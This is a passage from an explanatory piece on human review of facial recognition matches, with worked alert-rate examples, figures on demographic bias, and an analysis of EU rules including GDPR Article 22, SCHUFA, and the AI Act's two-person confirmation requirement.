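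These choices change the figures more than any reviewer can. If half the passengers pass during three rush hours, scanning only then would mean 20,000 faces and 2 false alerts a day, but it would miss anyone on the watchlist who travels at other times. Halving the watchlist would also leave about 2 false alerts, but the police would lose the correct alerts for everyone they removed. Refusing the deployment would prevent all alerts, correct and false, and 40,000 people a day would not be scanned. A mistake by the superintendent therefore affects everyone who uses the station, not just one person as an operator's mistake does.

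Alert rates in real deployments differ just as widely. The Metropolitan Police log records one alert for about every 1,700 faces, and most of its watchlists hold between 17,000 and 19,000 entries. British Transport Police describes typical lists of several hundred to a few thousand. Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* reports that the force scanned more than 500,000 faces in 18 deployments between February and July and got one alert, which was false. Watchlist size probably explains only part of this gap, since the places, the people listed and perhaps the thresholds also differed.

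The trial cost more than £320,000 and took nearly 100 hours of police time, and no alert led directly to an arrest. In August, the force extended the trial to London Underground stations. Transport for London (2026), which runs the Underground, said intelligence and crime data determined which stations would have the cameras. Commenting on the results, Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch said the force should drop the technology (*Zero success despite extortionate facial recognition rollout*).

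Only someone in command could have decided between these courses, because the officers at the screen had almost nothing to review. Under the force's policy, the authorising officer must weigh how far a deployment achieves policing objectives against the intrusion on passengers. A trial can be worth running to find out whether a technology works, but after half a million scans without an arrest, it is hard to see what counted in favour of continuing, unless the force expected different results underground or believed that the cameras deterred offenders. A single false alert in that many scans is a good result for accuracy, but it does not show that continuing would achieve policing objectives.

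### What a lower threshold does to the reviewers

Suppose the superintendent lowers the threshold to catch more wanted people, and 1 face in 1,000 now raises a false alert. With 40,000 faces a day, that makes 40 false alerts. The lower threshold might also find one or two more people on the list, but for simplicity this example keeps the number at 5. Staff now receive 45 alerts a day, and 40 of them are wrong. This false alert rate of 0.1% is the top of the range that British Transport Police's policy expects in most scenarios.

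The operator at the screen can manage 45 alerts a day, which take 45 minutes if each takes a minute. But if half the passengers pass during the three rush hours, about 22 alerts arrive in that time, one every 8 minutes. If each leads to a 10-minute conversation, one team of officers in the hall cannot keep up. At the old threshold, an alert came every 40 minutes during the rush, and the same team had time to spare.

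A careful operator would prevent much of this. One who rejects three out of four false alerts and wrongly rejects one in five correct ones would pass on about 7 alerts during the rush hours, or one every 26 minutes. But if the station also gives the operator ten security cameras to watch and requires a decision on every alert within 20 seconds, clicking "confirm" becomes the easy choice. The operator knows that an officer in the hall will look at the person anyway, and that missing a wanted murderer would be a far worse mistake than bothering a commuter. The log would still record that a person confirmed every match before anyone acted on it.

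The next table gives the average number of people stopped per day under both models. The figures use the careful operator's rates for every alert that someone reviews. An alert that nobody reviews lapses under human-in-the-loop and takes effect under human-on-the-loop.

| Day at the station | Human-in-the-loop: wrong people stopped | Human-in-the-loop: wanted people stopped | Human-on-the-loop: wrong people stopped | Human-on-the-loop: wanted people stopped |
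|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 alerts, 80% reviewed | 0.8 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 4.2 |
| 45 alerts, 80% reviewed | 8 | 3.2 | 16 | 4.2 |
| 45 alerts, 50% reviewed | 5 | 2 | 25 | 4.5 |
| 45 alerts, all let through | 40 | 5 | 40 | 5 |

Under human-in-the-loop, officers stop fewer of the wrong people but also fewer wanted ones. The difference between the models grows as reviewers fall behind, and disappears if they approve every match. The officers in the hall might still recognise some mistakes, but only after they have stopped someone.

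Operators who respond to alerts out of habit may reject them as well as confirm them. When 40 of 45 alerts are false, an operator who rejects every one is right 89% of the time but never finds anyone. In the Metropolitan Police log, 13 of about 2,400 alerts were false, so an operator who confirmed every one would be right more than 99% of the time. A very accurate system may therefore make careless confirmation harder to notice, because it almost never leads to a visible mistake.

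A similar number of alerts can also produce different results, depending on how many are correct. At a public event on 31 August, the Metropolitan Police got 43 alerts in under eight and a half hours on Kensington Park Road, nearly as many as the invented station gets after lowering its threshold. The force recorded none as false and made 26 arrests. Officers at the invented station would do about as much work but find at most five people on the list.

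A force can find out whether its operators are just clicking. British Transport Police's policy distinguishes the system false alert rate, which counts all the software's false alerts, from the operational rate, which counts those left after the operator has dismissed some. From these two rates, it is easy to calculate the operator's contribution:

share of false alerts dismissed = 1 − (operational rate / system rate)

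If the operator dismisses 30 of the 40 false alerts, the rates are 0.1% and 0.025%, and the share is 75%. If the operator confirms every alert, the two rates are equal and the share is zero. The calculation misses wrongly dismissed alerts, because nobody speaks to a person whose alert the operator has dismissed. If that person was on the list, the force would count the alert as false and the dismissal as correct.

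The Metropolitan Police log raises the same question as the Perth figures. Its column for "unconfirmed" false alerts is zero in every entry up to 7 September. British Transport Police uses "confirmed" for results that officers established by speaking to the person. If the Metropolitan Police uses the word the same way, then either its officers rejected no false alerts at the screen or it leaves rejected alerts out of the log.

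### Searching recorded images

Suppose a thief steals a suitcase at the same station and a security camera records him. A detective searches a police archive with a still from the footage and gets a list of 20 faces.

Under human-in-the-loop, nothing happens until an examiner picks a face from the list or decides that none fits. The examiner can take an hour and ask a colleague, because nobody has to be stopped before they leave. Under human-on-the-loop, the software might enter the top name in the case file as a suspect and assign someone to visit that person, unless a supervisor removes the name within a day. Under human-in-command, the person in charge decides which offences justify a search, which archive to use and how long the list should be.

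The archive can be very large. For a test of search software, the German Federal Criminal Police Office supplied about 4.8 million photographs of some 3 million people, according to Fraunhofer IGD (2019), the research institute that ran the test. The institute did not link photographs of the same person, so one person could appear on a list several times. It also ran 10,000 searches for people who were not in the database, so every name listed in those searches would be wrong.

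The examiners' workload depends on how many faces each search returns. Liberty Investigates' *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases* gives 4,727 searches by British Transport Police in 2022, or about 13 a day. If each returned 20 faces, examiners would have to look at 260 a day. If the force extended the list to 50 faces to improve the chance of including the culprit, they would have to look at 650, which would take almost 11 hours at a minute per face. Examiners would then be tempted to look at only the first few faces and trust the ranking.

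A wrong choice is also harder to correct than at the station, where Anna can show her identity card and the officer will see that she is not the wanted woman. If an examiner wrongly picks a man from the archive, his card only confirms that he is the man in the archive photograph. He has to show that he isn't the man in the security footage, perhaps weeks after the theft, when he may no longer remember where he was.

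### A shop that keeps people out

Suppose a supermarket with 2,000 customers a day uses live facial recognition to exclude people its staff have caught stealing. If the system falsely flagged 1 face in 10,000, it would produce a false alert about once every five days. If it falsely flagged 1 in 1,000, it would produce about two a day.

With human-in-the-loop, a guard compares the pictures and decides whether to speak to the customer. With human-on-the-loop, the door stays closed unless the manager opens it. The owner is in command and decides whether to use the system, what gets someone onto the list, how long they stay on it and whether other branches receive their picture. Unlike the superintendent, the owner may have been the victim of the thefts, and so may be less inclined to remove anyone from the list.

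Fraser Sampson, a former British commissioner for biometrics and surveillance cameras, told Liberty Investigates that retailers succeed by keeping offenders out and the police succeed by making arrests. He is a non-executive director of Facewatch, a company that sells facial recognition to shops, but the distinction holds. It also affects how errors come to light, because an arrest leads to identity checks and perhaps a court case, where someone is likely to discover a mistake. An exclusion ends when the customer leaves, and a shop that counts every exclusion as a success would count the mistaken ones too.

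The customer may have no way to prove the mistake, because an identity card cannot show that they are not the thief if the shop knows the thief only as a face on its own footage. The result is less serious than an arrest, but it may recur on every visit, and in a village with one supermarket it might mean a long drive to buy food.

### Combining the models

British Transport Police uses all three models in a single deployment, each for a different decision. Its policy describes human review of alerts as the "human in the loop decision-making process" and assigns other officers to supervise and command.

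| Person in British Transport Police's policy | Decision | Main information | If this person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator and engagement officer | Whether to act on an alert | Two images, the conditions and the person in the hall | Nobody approaches the passenger |
| Silver Commander, an inspector or above | Whether to suspend or end the deployment | Reviews by the officer in charge on site, and reported faults | The deployment continues |
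| Authorising officer, normally a superintendent or above | Whether to deploy, and on what terms | Crime data, intelligence and impact assessments | The deployment does not begin |

In Baum and Laux's terms, the operator and the authorising officer are gates and the Silver Commander is a switch. At the invented station, officers might have stopped 12 people by 10:00 on the first day with the lower threshold, 10 of whom were not on the list. The operator sees one alert at a time and may not notice the pattern. The Silver Commander, who sees the running total, could suspend the cameras. The superintendent could then raise the threshold for the next day or decide that the station doesn't need cameras.

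This depends on information passing between them. If the log contains only the operator's decisions, the Silver Commander sees 12 confirmed matches and may conclude that the system is working well. British Transport Police requires engagement officers to tell the operator how each conversation ended, which solves this problem if they do it. The force has up to 31 days to review a deployment, but generally deletes the images from alerts within 24 hours. A reviewer in the third week could still find Anna on the ordinary camera footage, which the force keeps for up to 31 days, but would usually no longer have the alert itself, with the two images side by side, and would have to reconstruct what the operator saw.

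Baum and Laux recommend having some people review patterns across many decisions and others check compliance with the law and the organisation's rules. Both groups can help only if they are independent enough to disagree. At British Transport Police, the Gold Commander, who has overall charge of a deployment, may also authorise it. The Head of Intelligence normally approves the watchlist and chairs the board that approves the force's rules on facial recognition. The force also answers to an outside body, the British Transport Police Authority, at regular public meetings, but these are too infrequent to stop a deployment while it is going wrong.

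The British government plans to give some of this power to a new independent body outside the police, which could pause deployments anywhere in the country, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. Police forces could presumably continue unless the body intervened, and it could do so only if they gave it their results in time.

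## Why do people object to fully automated final decisions?

A fully automated final decision takes effect without any person deciding that it should. For example, a station gate might lock, or a shop door stay shut, when the software reports a match. Critics say that such decisions harm innocent people when the software is wrong, that this happens to some groups more often than others, and that a match does not show whether a stop is justified. They also say that people deserve an explanation and someone accountable for what happened to them. EU data protection law restricts these decisions on similar grounds. Some of the objections support having a person check each match, but others apply just as much when a person does check.

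### The cost of errors

One objection is that when a system acts automatically, an innocent person suffers the consequences of every false match, whereas someone who looked at the pictures first would prevent at least some of these mistakes.

False matches harm people. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes an American retailer that confronted and sometimes banned customers because of false matches, and searched an 11-year-old girl. It also mentions a grandmother in Tennessee who was wrongly jailed for nearly six months. But people carried out the search and the jailing, so these cases don't show that human involvement prevents such harm.

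It is less certain that a reviewer does more good than harm, because reviewers also reject correct matches. POST, the British Parliament's research office, reports that 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts from the Metropolitan Police's live system in 2024–25 were correct, at a threshold of 0.6. Suppose a reviewer had caught eight of the ten false alerts and wrongly dismissed 5% of the correct ones. Eight innocent people would have walked on undisturbed, but so would 103 people on the watchlist. Review is worth having only if

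harm of a wrong stop / harm of a missed match > (correct alerts × share wrongly dismissed) / (false alerts × share caught)

Here the right-hand side is 103 / 8, so a wrong stop would have to be about 13 times as bad as a missed match for the review to be worthwhile. If one alert in ten had been false, the same reviewer would have spared 166 innocent people and let 93 listed people go, and a wrong stop would need to be only about 0.6 times as bad. The argument from error therefore weakens as the software improves, which is a problem for anyone who bases the whole case for human review on it.

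Two things can make this objection strong again. First, a reviewer who has information that the software lacks, such as the person's height or name, may catch false matches without losing many correct ones. Second, some harms are easier to repair than others. Police who miss a wanted man may find him the next week, but they cannot give back six months in jail to someone wrongly held. A ratio of 13 may therefore be acceptable if a match automatically leads to an arrest, but not if it leads to a polite question.

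### Error rates by ethnicity, sex and age

The argument from discrimination is that if the software makes more errors about some groups, those groups will also face automatic action more often. The strength of this argument depends on the particular software and threshold. Testers measure the false positive identification rate, which is the share of searches for people not in the database that return someone anyway. They also measure the true positive identification rate, which is the share of searches for people in the database that return the right person.

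In *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the Cognitec software that British police used to search the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody photographs. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras with some police cadets, and searched for them in a database of about 180,000 images, with equal numbers for each combination of three ethnic groups and two sexes. People chose their own ethnic group, so the figures reflect skin colour only indirectly.

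| Group | False match at 0.70 | False match at 0.80 | False match at 0.85 | Right person found at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 32.6% | 2.7% | 0.2% | 91.9% |
| White women | 14.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 92.1% |
| White men | 8.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 90.5% |
| Asian women | 48.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 38.6% | 5.3% | 0.4% | 99.0% |
| Black women | 71.6% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 83.0% |
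| Aged 12–20 | 33.8% | 3.3% | 0.3% | 90.1% |
| Aged 21–29 | 44.5% | 5.2% | 0.7% | 92.1% |
| Aged 30–41 | 36.9% | 2.2% | 0.0% | 93.9% |
| Aged 42–76 | 15.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 91.4% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the rate of false matches was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. It was 1.5% for men and 3.8% for women. The rate was much higher for Black women (9.9%) than for Black men. The figure for Black women comes from only 60 volunteers and has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 15%.

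At 0.90, the software returned no false matches for any group, which removed that inequality. But it also missed more people who were in the database, and it missed some groups more than others. It found 97.9% of Asian people, 91.3% of white people and 86.9% of Black people.

The British government's *Summary* (2025) of the test does not name the threshold that the police use, but it reports that the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches at that setting. The laboratory's results suggest that this threshold is about 0.80 or lower. According to Liberty Investigates, police forces had successfully lobbied to keep a setting they knew was biased, after complaining that a more accurate one produced fewer potential suspects. In this case people chose the biased setting, and a rule that someone must check each match would not have stopped them.

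The real archive is also about 100 times larger than the test database, and false matches increase with the size of an archive, as they do with the length of a watchlist. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) gives a proportional rule that holds as long as false matches are rare. By that rule, the 0.2% at a threshold of 0.85 would become roughly 20% in the full archive. This estimate is crude because the real archive has a different mix of people and the police search with different pictures.

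The people harmed are those whose photographs the search returns, and they usually belong to the same group as the person in the probe. The laboratory calculated the results for probes with the same mix of people as police arrests in England and Wales. Black women made up about 1% of those arrests but would be 9% of the people the software wrongly ranked first at a threshold of 0.70. White men made up 69% of the arrests and would be 29% of those wrongly ranked first.

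Other software gives different results. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the tested version dates from 2020 and that Cognitec has updated it several times since. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, has bought a replacement from another company, Idemia. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), Idemia's software made no errors for any group at thresholds between 3052 and 3981 on its own scale. Outside that range, error rates differed between groups. At a threshold of 2010, the rate of false matches was 8.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 2.8% for those over 41. At 7727, the software found 97.4% of Asian people, 95.2% of white people and 92.5% of Black people.

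Live systems show the same pattern at or near the thresholds that police use. Computer Weekly quotes the laboratory's earlier test of NEC software, in which Black people had significantly more false matches than Asian or white people at thresholds of 0.58 and 0.56. In the Corsight test, a threshold of 55 and a watchlist of 18,000 produced a false alert for about one passer-by in 5,700. The laboratory judged the system equitable at that threshold but not at 50, where the worst-affected group had more than one false alert per 1,000 people.

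The favourable finding at 55 rests on very little data. Even with a watchlist of 180,000, only three volunteers (an Asian man, a Black woman and a Black man) triggered a false alert. That is too few to establish or rule out a difference between groups.

Thresholds do not transfer from one product to another. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex police pause* reports a campaign group's complaint that Essex Police justified its threshold of 0.6 with the laboratory's test of NEC's software, although the force uses Corsight's.

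A live system can also discriminate through its correct matches. Computer Weekly reports that in a University of Cambridge study published in March 2026, the system in Essex was significantly more likely to correctly identify Black participants than other participants. Matt Bland, a criminologist who worked on the study, said that a Black offender who passes the cameras has a greater chance of being caught. Human reviewers cannot correct this, because they never see the white offenders whom the software misses.

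*Policing FRT*, by INCLO, an international network of civil liberties organisations, quotes a 2019 finding by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that most face recognition algorithms had different error rates for different demographic groups. These differences vary by algorithm, so no single error rate for Black women or for teenagers applies to facial recognition in general.

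The British government responded to the findings on Cognitec by saying that a trained user and an investigator look at every potential match. The laboratory deliberately left human review out of its tests, so they can neither confirm nor refute this, and the government has asked the police inspectorate to investigate. But review that worked equally well for every group would not narrow the relative gap between them. If reviewers dismissed 80% of false matches in each group, the rate at a threshold of 0.80 would fall from 9.9% to about 2% for Black women and from 0.1% to 0.02% for white women. Far fewer innocent people would come under suspicion, but Black women would still be about 100 times as likely as white women to be falsely matched. To narrow the gap, reviewers would have to be better at spotting false matches for the groups with the most of them. Changing the software or the threshold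 is a more direct remedy.

### What a match leaves open

Even when the software correctly matches a man at a station gate to a watchlist, the match alone does not show whether the police should stop him. A court may have withdrawn the warrant that morning, or he may already have reported to another police station. He may be taking a sick child to hospital, while the police want him only for an unpaid fine.

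In London, 2,067 correct alerts led to 962 arrests, so more than half apparently did not lead to an arrest. The police may have no reason to arrest someone who is on a watchlist because they are missing, for example. A system that automatically detained everyone it correctly recognised would therefore have detained many people without good reason.

In an investigation, knowing who someone is gives even less basis for a decision about them. A correct match between a shop's footage and a custody photograph shows that a man was in the shop, but not that he stole anything. The government's *Summary* therefore describes search results as intelligence rather than evidence, and requires investigators to look for corroboration before making any decision.

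This objection is stronger than the one from error because better face matching does not answer it. But it does not show that a person must do everything. Software could check every match against an up-to-date register of warrants, probably faster and more reliably than an officer with a printed list. Whether a stop is proportionate, however, can depend on circumstances that nobody has entered in a database, such as the sick child whom the officer in the hall can see. An operator at a distant screen may have little more information than the software, so the objection supports having someone on the spot decide more than it supports having a remote operator confirm the match.

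### Dignity, reasons and responsibility

INCLO argues that the risks to human rights would grow even if facial recognition were accurate 100% of the time. It quotes the EDPB, which warns that the technology turns the face into a kind of licence plate, while dignity requires that people "are not treated as mere objects". It adds that every search treats everyone in the database as a potential suspect, which intrudes on the presumption of innocence.

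If this is right, the harm is done before any reviewer sees a match, so the argument counts against scanning crowds at all, whether or not a person confirms the result.

A narrower argument from dignity does concern automation. If a gate wrongly locks someone out, they have nobody to tell "that isn't me", and being heard may matter to them even if it does not change the result. People who care only about results would prefer a gate that is wrong once in 1,000 cases to a courteous officer who is wrong once in 100. The disagreement is about whether a fair hearing has value in itself, so lower error rates won't settle it.

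The demand for reasons is more practical. A passenger told only that her score was above the threshold knows why the gate locked but has nothing to dispute. If an officer shows her a photograph and says she looks like the woman in it, she has something to answer. A screen on the gate could display the same photograph, but it would show strangers the faces of wanted people and could not consider her reply.

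People also want someone to answer for a mistake. An organisation cannot legally escape responsibility by automating, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires whoever controls the processing to be able to demonstrate compliance. In practice, it is often hard to find out what happened. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the bias in the police software only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. INCLO raises a similar problem for individuals, who cannot seek a remedy if the police never tell them that facial recognition led to the stop.

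All this happened in a system where people reviewed every result. Human review makes it easier to find someone to question about a decision, but that person may not be responsible for the error. An officer who confirms a false match may take the blame for a threshold that someone else chose.

### The rules in the GDPR and the Law Enforcement Directive

Two EU laws turn these objections into rules. The GDPR covers most processing of personal data, including a shop's use of facial recognition. The Law Enforcement Directive covers police and other authorities when they prevent, investigate or prosecute crime, and each member state must put it into national law.

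Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them similarly significantly. It allows three exceptions:

- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

Where the exception is a contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A further paragraph, which matters more for facial recognition, forbids basing even these decisions on sensitive data, including biometric data used to identify someone, unless the person has explicitly consented or the processing is necessary for a substantial public interest on the basis of law. In either case, the organisation needs suitable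 safeguards.

Suppose a supermarket's door automatically refuses entry to anyone its software recognises as a thief. If the refusal affects people significantly, as it might in a village with one shop, the supermarket needs their explicit consent or a law that permits such doors. Suspected thieves are unlikely to consent, so without such a law a person must really make the decision. The supermarket still needs a separate legal basis for scanning its customers' faces.

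Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive requires member states to prohibit decisions based solely on automated processing that have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them. The only exception is for decisions that EU or national law authorises with appropriate safeguards, including at least the right to human intervention, so a person's consent or a contract is not enough. These decisions may use sensitive data only with suitable safeguards, and the directive prohibits all profiling that leads to discrimination on the basis of such data.

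Neither article is an absolute ban. A national parliament could in principle authorise station gates that lock automatically for wanted people, if it provided the safeguards and met the other requirements of EU law. The right to human intervention may then help passengers only after the gate has locked, and only if they know about the right and ask for it.

The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' study of all member states, *The Law Enforcement Directive* (2026), found problems in how the police rules are understood, followed and supervised.

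### SCHUFA and the meaning of "decision"

An organisation might hope to avoid these rules by having software produce a result and leaving the last step to someone else. The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) dealt with such a case in 2023. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and the general method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

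In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA, the CJEU set out three conditions for Article 22: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The court interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically, and according to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. Where a score plays such a determining role, producing it is already an automated decision.

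The court was concerned about a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* concludes that human involvement did not help, because bank employees followed the scores almost every time. That is right about the outcome, but the court did not have to examine how carefully they thought, because it treated the decision as having been made earlier, when no person was involved.

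In facial recognition, the closest parallel to credit scoring is a company that keeps a shared watchlist and sends alerts to shops. If the shops turn away nearly everyone it flags, the company's match may itself count as the decision. Article 22 covers automated processing in general, including but not limited to profiling, which weakens the objection that a match only identifies someone while a credit score evaluates their behaviour.

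Police use is harder to classify. The judgment interprets the GDPR, not the directive, although the two articles have similar wording, and a police alert normally leads to a conversation rather than a refusal. The frequency test that worked for banks could also mislead, because when the software is very accurate, careful and careless officers both confirm almost every alert.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion, is especially influential where the law assumes that a person decides but the machine's output in fact steers the decision. They consider this bias hard to prove, partly because for many decisions nobody knows what the unbiased result would have been. Reviews of facial recognition matches are easier to test, because an identity check often shows whether the match was correct.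 A police force could also add known false matches to the queue and count how many its officers confirm.

### Ligue des droits humains and the individual review of hits

The SCHUFA case concerns when human involvement is too late or too slight to matter. An earlier ruling on air passengers covers in more detail what human review should involve. Under a 2016 directive, airlines send booking data, known as passenger name records, to a national unit that automatically compares them with police databases and preset criteria. A hit may put a passenger under suspicion of terrorism or serious crime. European Law Blog's *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive* explains that the directive requires a person to review every hit individually by non-automated means.

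The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights organisation, challenged the Belgian law that implemented the directive. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the CJEU let the directive stand but interpreted it narrowly. It limited the powers to what is strictly necessary, according to its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022).

According to the article *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, the judgment requires member states to set clear and precise objective criteria that let officials verify, during the review, whether a hit is valid. When the procedure is over, the people affected must be able to decide, with full knowledge of the relevant facts, whether to go to court.

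The court also objected to systems that can change their assessment criteria without human intervention, since the directive requires criteria set in advance. EU Reporter described this more loosely as ruling out self-learning systems. The court added that if nobody can understand why a program produced a hit, the passenger may be unable to challenge it effectively.

The ruling binds authorities that handle passenger data, not police forces that scan faces, but a commuter who looks like a suspect is in much the same position as a passenger who shares a suspect's name. If a court applied the same standard to the review of facial recognition matches, an officer's report that the two pictures looked alike would not be enough. The force would need written criteria for comparing them, and the commuter would need enough information afterwards to complain.

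The reasoning on self-learning systems applies less directly to a facial recognition network whose criteria stay fixed after its provider has trained it. Nobody can say exactly why such a network gave two faces a score of 0.72, but this matters much less if an officer can point to the two pictures and explain what matches and what doesn't than if the score alone locks a gate.

### The case for automation

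The best algorithms outperform most people at comparing faces, and people cannot match them in large searches. In the laboratory's test, the Idemia software ranked the right person first in all 3,513 searches for people who were in the database. Even the criticised Cognitec software did so in 3,510. An official who spent ten seconds on each of the 180,000 photographs would need 500 hours for a single search.

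Software also gives the same two images the same score at the start and end of a shift, however serious the suspected crime. Its biases are much easier to measure than those of every officer who reviews matches. The laboratory tested for them by running thousands of searches and separating the results by ethnicity, sex and age. A force that finds a bias in its software can change a threshold in minutes, but retraining hundreds of people takes much longer. Always requiring a person to decide could therefore make some decisions worse.

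A system that makes no errors in a test can still make errors in use. By a standard rule of thumb, if about 3,900 independent searches produce no false match, the true false-match rate could be as high as one in 1,300. The searches were not independent, because they used pictures of the same 401 people several times. If errors cluster on particular faces, that upper limit is closer to one in 130. The pictures were also mostly sharp and well framed, unlike much security footage.

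Supporters of automation can also point to passport gates, which travellers at many airports use every day without much complaint. Software decides whether to open the gate, usually without an officer looking at the traveller. Supporters can fairly ask why people who accept this at a border should reject it in a railway station.

A passport gate only verifies a claimed identity, while a live system in a station searches a whole watchlist. Suppose both use a threshold that wrongly matches one pair of strangers in 10,000. Someone with a stolen passport would have a one in 10,000 chance of getting through the gate. In the station, with a watchlist of 10,000 people, about 63% of passers-by who aren't on the list would trigger a false alert. The station therefore needs a far stricter threshold, and accuracy at a gate doesn't guarantee accuracy there.

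The effects of an error differ too. When a passport gate wrongly matches a traveller to someone else's passport, it lets an impostor in, and the state bears the consequences. When it fails to recognise the rightful owner, it sends them to an officer, who looks at the passport and usually lets them through. The gate can therefore admit people automatically, but an officer handles those it rejects. The gate's task is also narrower, because a citizen returning home with a valid passport has a right to enter, so the border guard mainly needs to establish identity.

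Live facial recognition already makes some final decisions automatically. It lets everyone who does not match the watchlist pass, and nobody reviews those decisions or asks for a review. Automating the decision to leave people alone is much easier to defend than automating the decision to stop them, so the objections concern the few people for whom a match has unwelcome consequences. Article 11 of the directive makes the same distinction by referring to adverse legal effects.

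An automated gate can be unfair even if an officer checks the travellers it rejects. At the very strict threshold of 7727, the Idemia software would fail to match about 10% of Black women to their own photographs, compared with about 5% of Black men. An airport using such a threshold would open the gate for most travellers and regularly send Black women to queue for an officer. The officer would correct each mistake, but these women would still wait longer than the travellers the gate let through.

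## What does EU law require before anyone acts on a match?

From 2 December 2027, the AI Act will forbid organisations to act on a match from a remote biometric identification system until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law may exempt police and border authorities from this rule. For now, the data protection rules on automated decisions, and one sentence of the Act about live police systems that already applies, are the main protections for people whom a system picks out.

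### What the overseer must be able to do

Article 14 sets the oversight requirements for all high-risk systems and mainly binds providers. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards into the software, specify safeguards for the deployer to carry out, or both. These safeguards must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

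Paragraph 4 lists what the provider must enable the people in charge of oversight to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected results
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or halt it safely, for example with a stop button.

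The operator who sees Anna's alert at the station would need to know that the software does worse with poor pictures, and that a similarity score is not a probability. The operator must also be free to reject the alert and able to stop the cameras.

The provider can supply all of these abilities to an operator who never uses them. Much also depends on conditions the deployer controls, such as how many other screens the operator has to watch. The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the deployer's duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

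Article 26 sets no minimum time per alert and no test that reviewers must pass. But it lists competence and training separately, so a certificate from a half-day course should not be enough if the person cannot tell similar faces apart. A guard who needs the manager's permission to reject an alert lacks authority, and an operator who gets no relief during a six-hour shift arguably lacks support. Deployers could dispute these readings, because the article also leaves them free to organise their own staff.

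### Two people must confirm the match

Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for RBI. The safeguards must ensure that the deployer takes no action or decision based on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

The rule is broad because "action", on an ordinary reading, covers locking a station gate, sending a patrol towards Anna, asking for her name and entering a man in a case file as a suspect. An identity check cannot serve as one of the two confirmations, because asking for the card is already an action. The officer in the hall could be the second person, but would have to compare Anna with the picture and reach a conclusion before walking over. If either person rejects the match, nobody may act.

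The rule would have no effect if providers could avoid it by saying that their software only suggests candidates and never identifies anyone, because every RBI system produces possible matches that are to some degree uncertain.

The rule also applies to private companies, which could be awkward for a supermarket with one guard on duty at night. But according to Recital 73, in the Act's explanatory preamble, the person operating the system may be one of the two people who confirm a match, and the two may work for different organisations (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Recital 73*). The guard could confirm the match in the shop while an employee of the company that runs a shared watchlist confirms it from an office. However, that employee might be reluctant to reject matches from software that the company sells.

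Paragraph 5 describes what the provider's safeguards must achieve, and the deployer's own duty is to follow the instructions for use. If a provider left the two-person rule out of its instructions, a shop using the system might argue that it had broken no duty of its own. That argument would be weak, because the paragraph expressly concerns actions "by the deployer". A good provider would prevent the dispute, for example by building software that shows an alert to staff on the floor only after two users have confirmed it, although one guard could still get around this by using a colleague's login.

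### What "separately" demands

The Act does not define "separately". Suppose an operator confirms an alert and asks a colleague, "That's him, isn't it?" The colleague glances at the screen and confirms four seconds later. The log contains confirmations by two people. According to recital 73, the rule should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and it could be enough for the system's logs to record the separate checks automatically. The deployer could cite both points in its defence.

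The better reading is that each person must reach a conclusion without knowing the other's. Otherwise the word "separately" would add almost nothing to "at least two". The recital also supports this reading by describing the rule as an enhanced form of oversight. On this reading, the recital's passage about logs concerns how the checks are proved. The two people need not fill in forms, but they must still do the checks, because a recital can guide the interpretation of an article but cannot override it.

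The difference affects how many mistakes get through. Let p be the share of alerts that one reviewer confirms, and let r be the correlation between two equally good reviewers, which is 0 if their judgments are independent and 1 if they always agree. The share that both confirm is then:

p² + r × p × (1 − p)

The table shows the effect of adding a second, equally able reviewer at the invented station, where the careful operator confirmed 10 of the 40 false alerts and 4 of the 5 correct ones.

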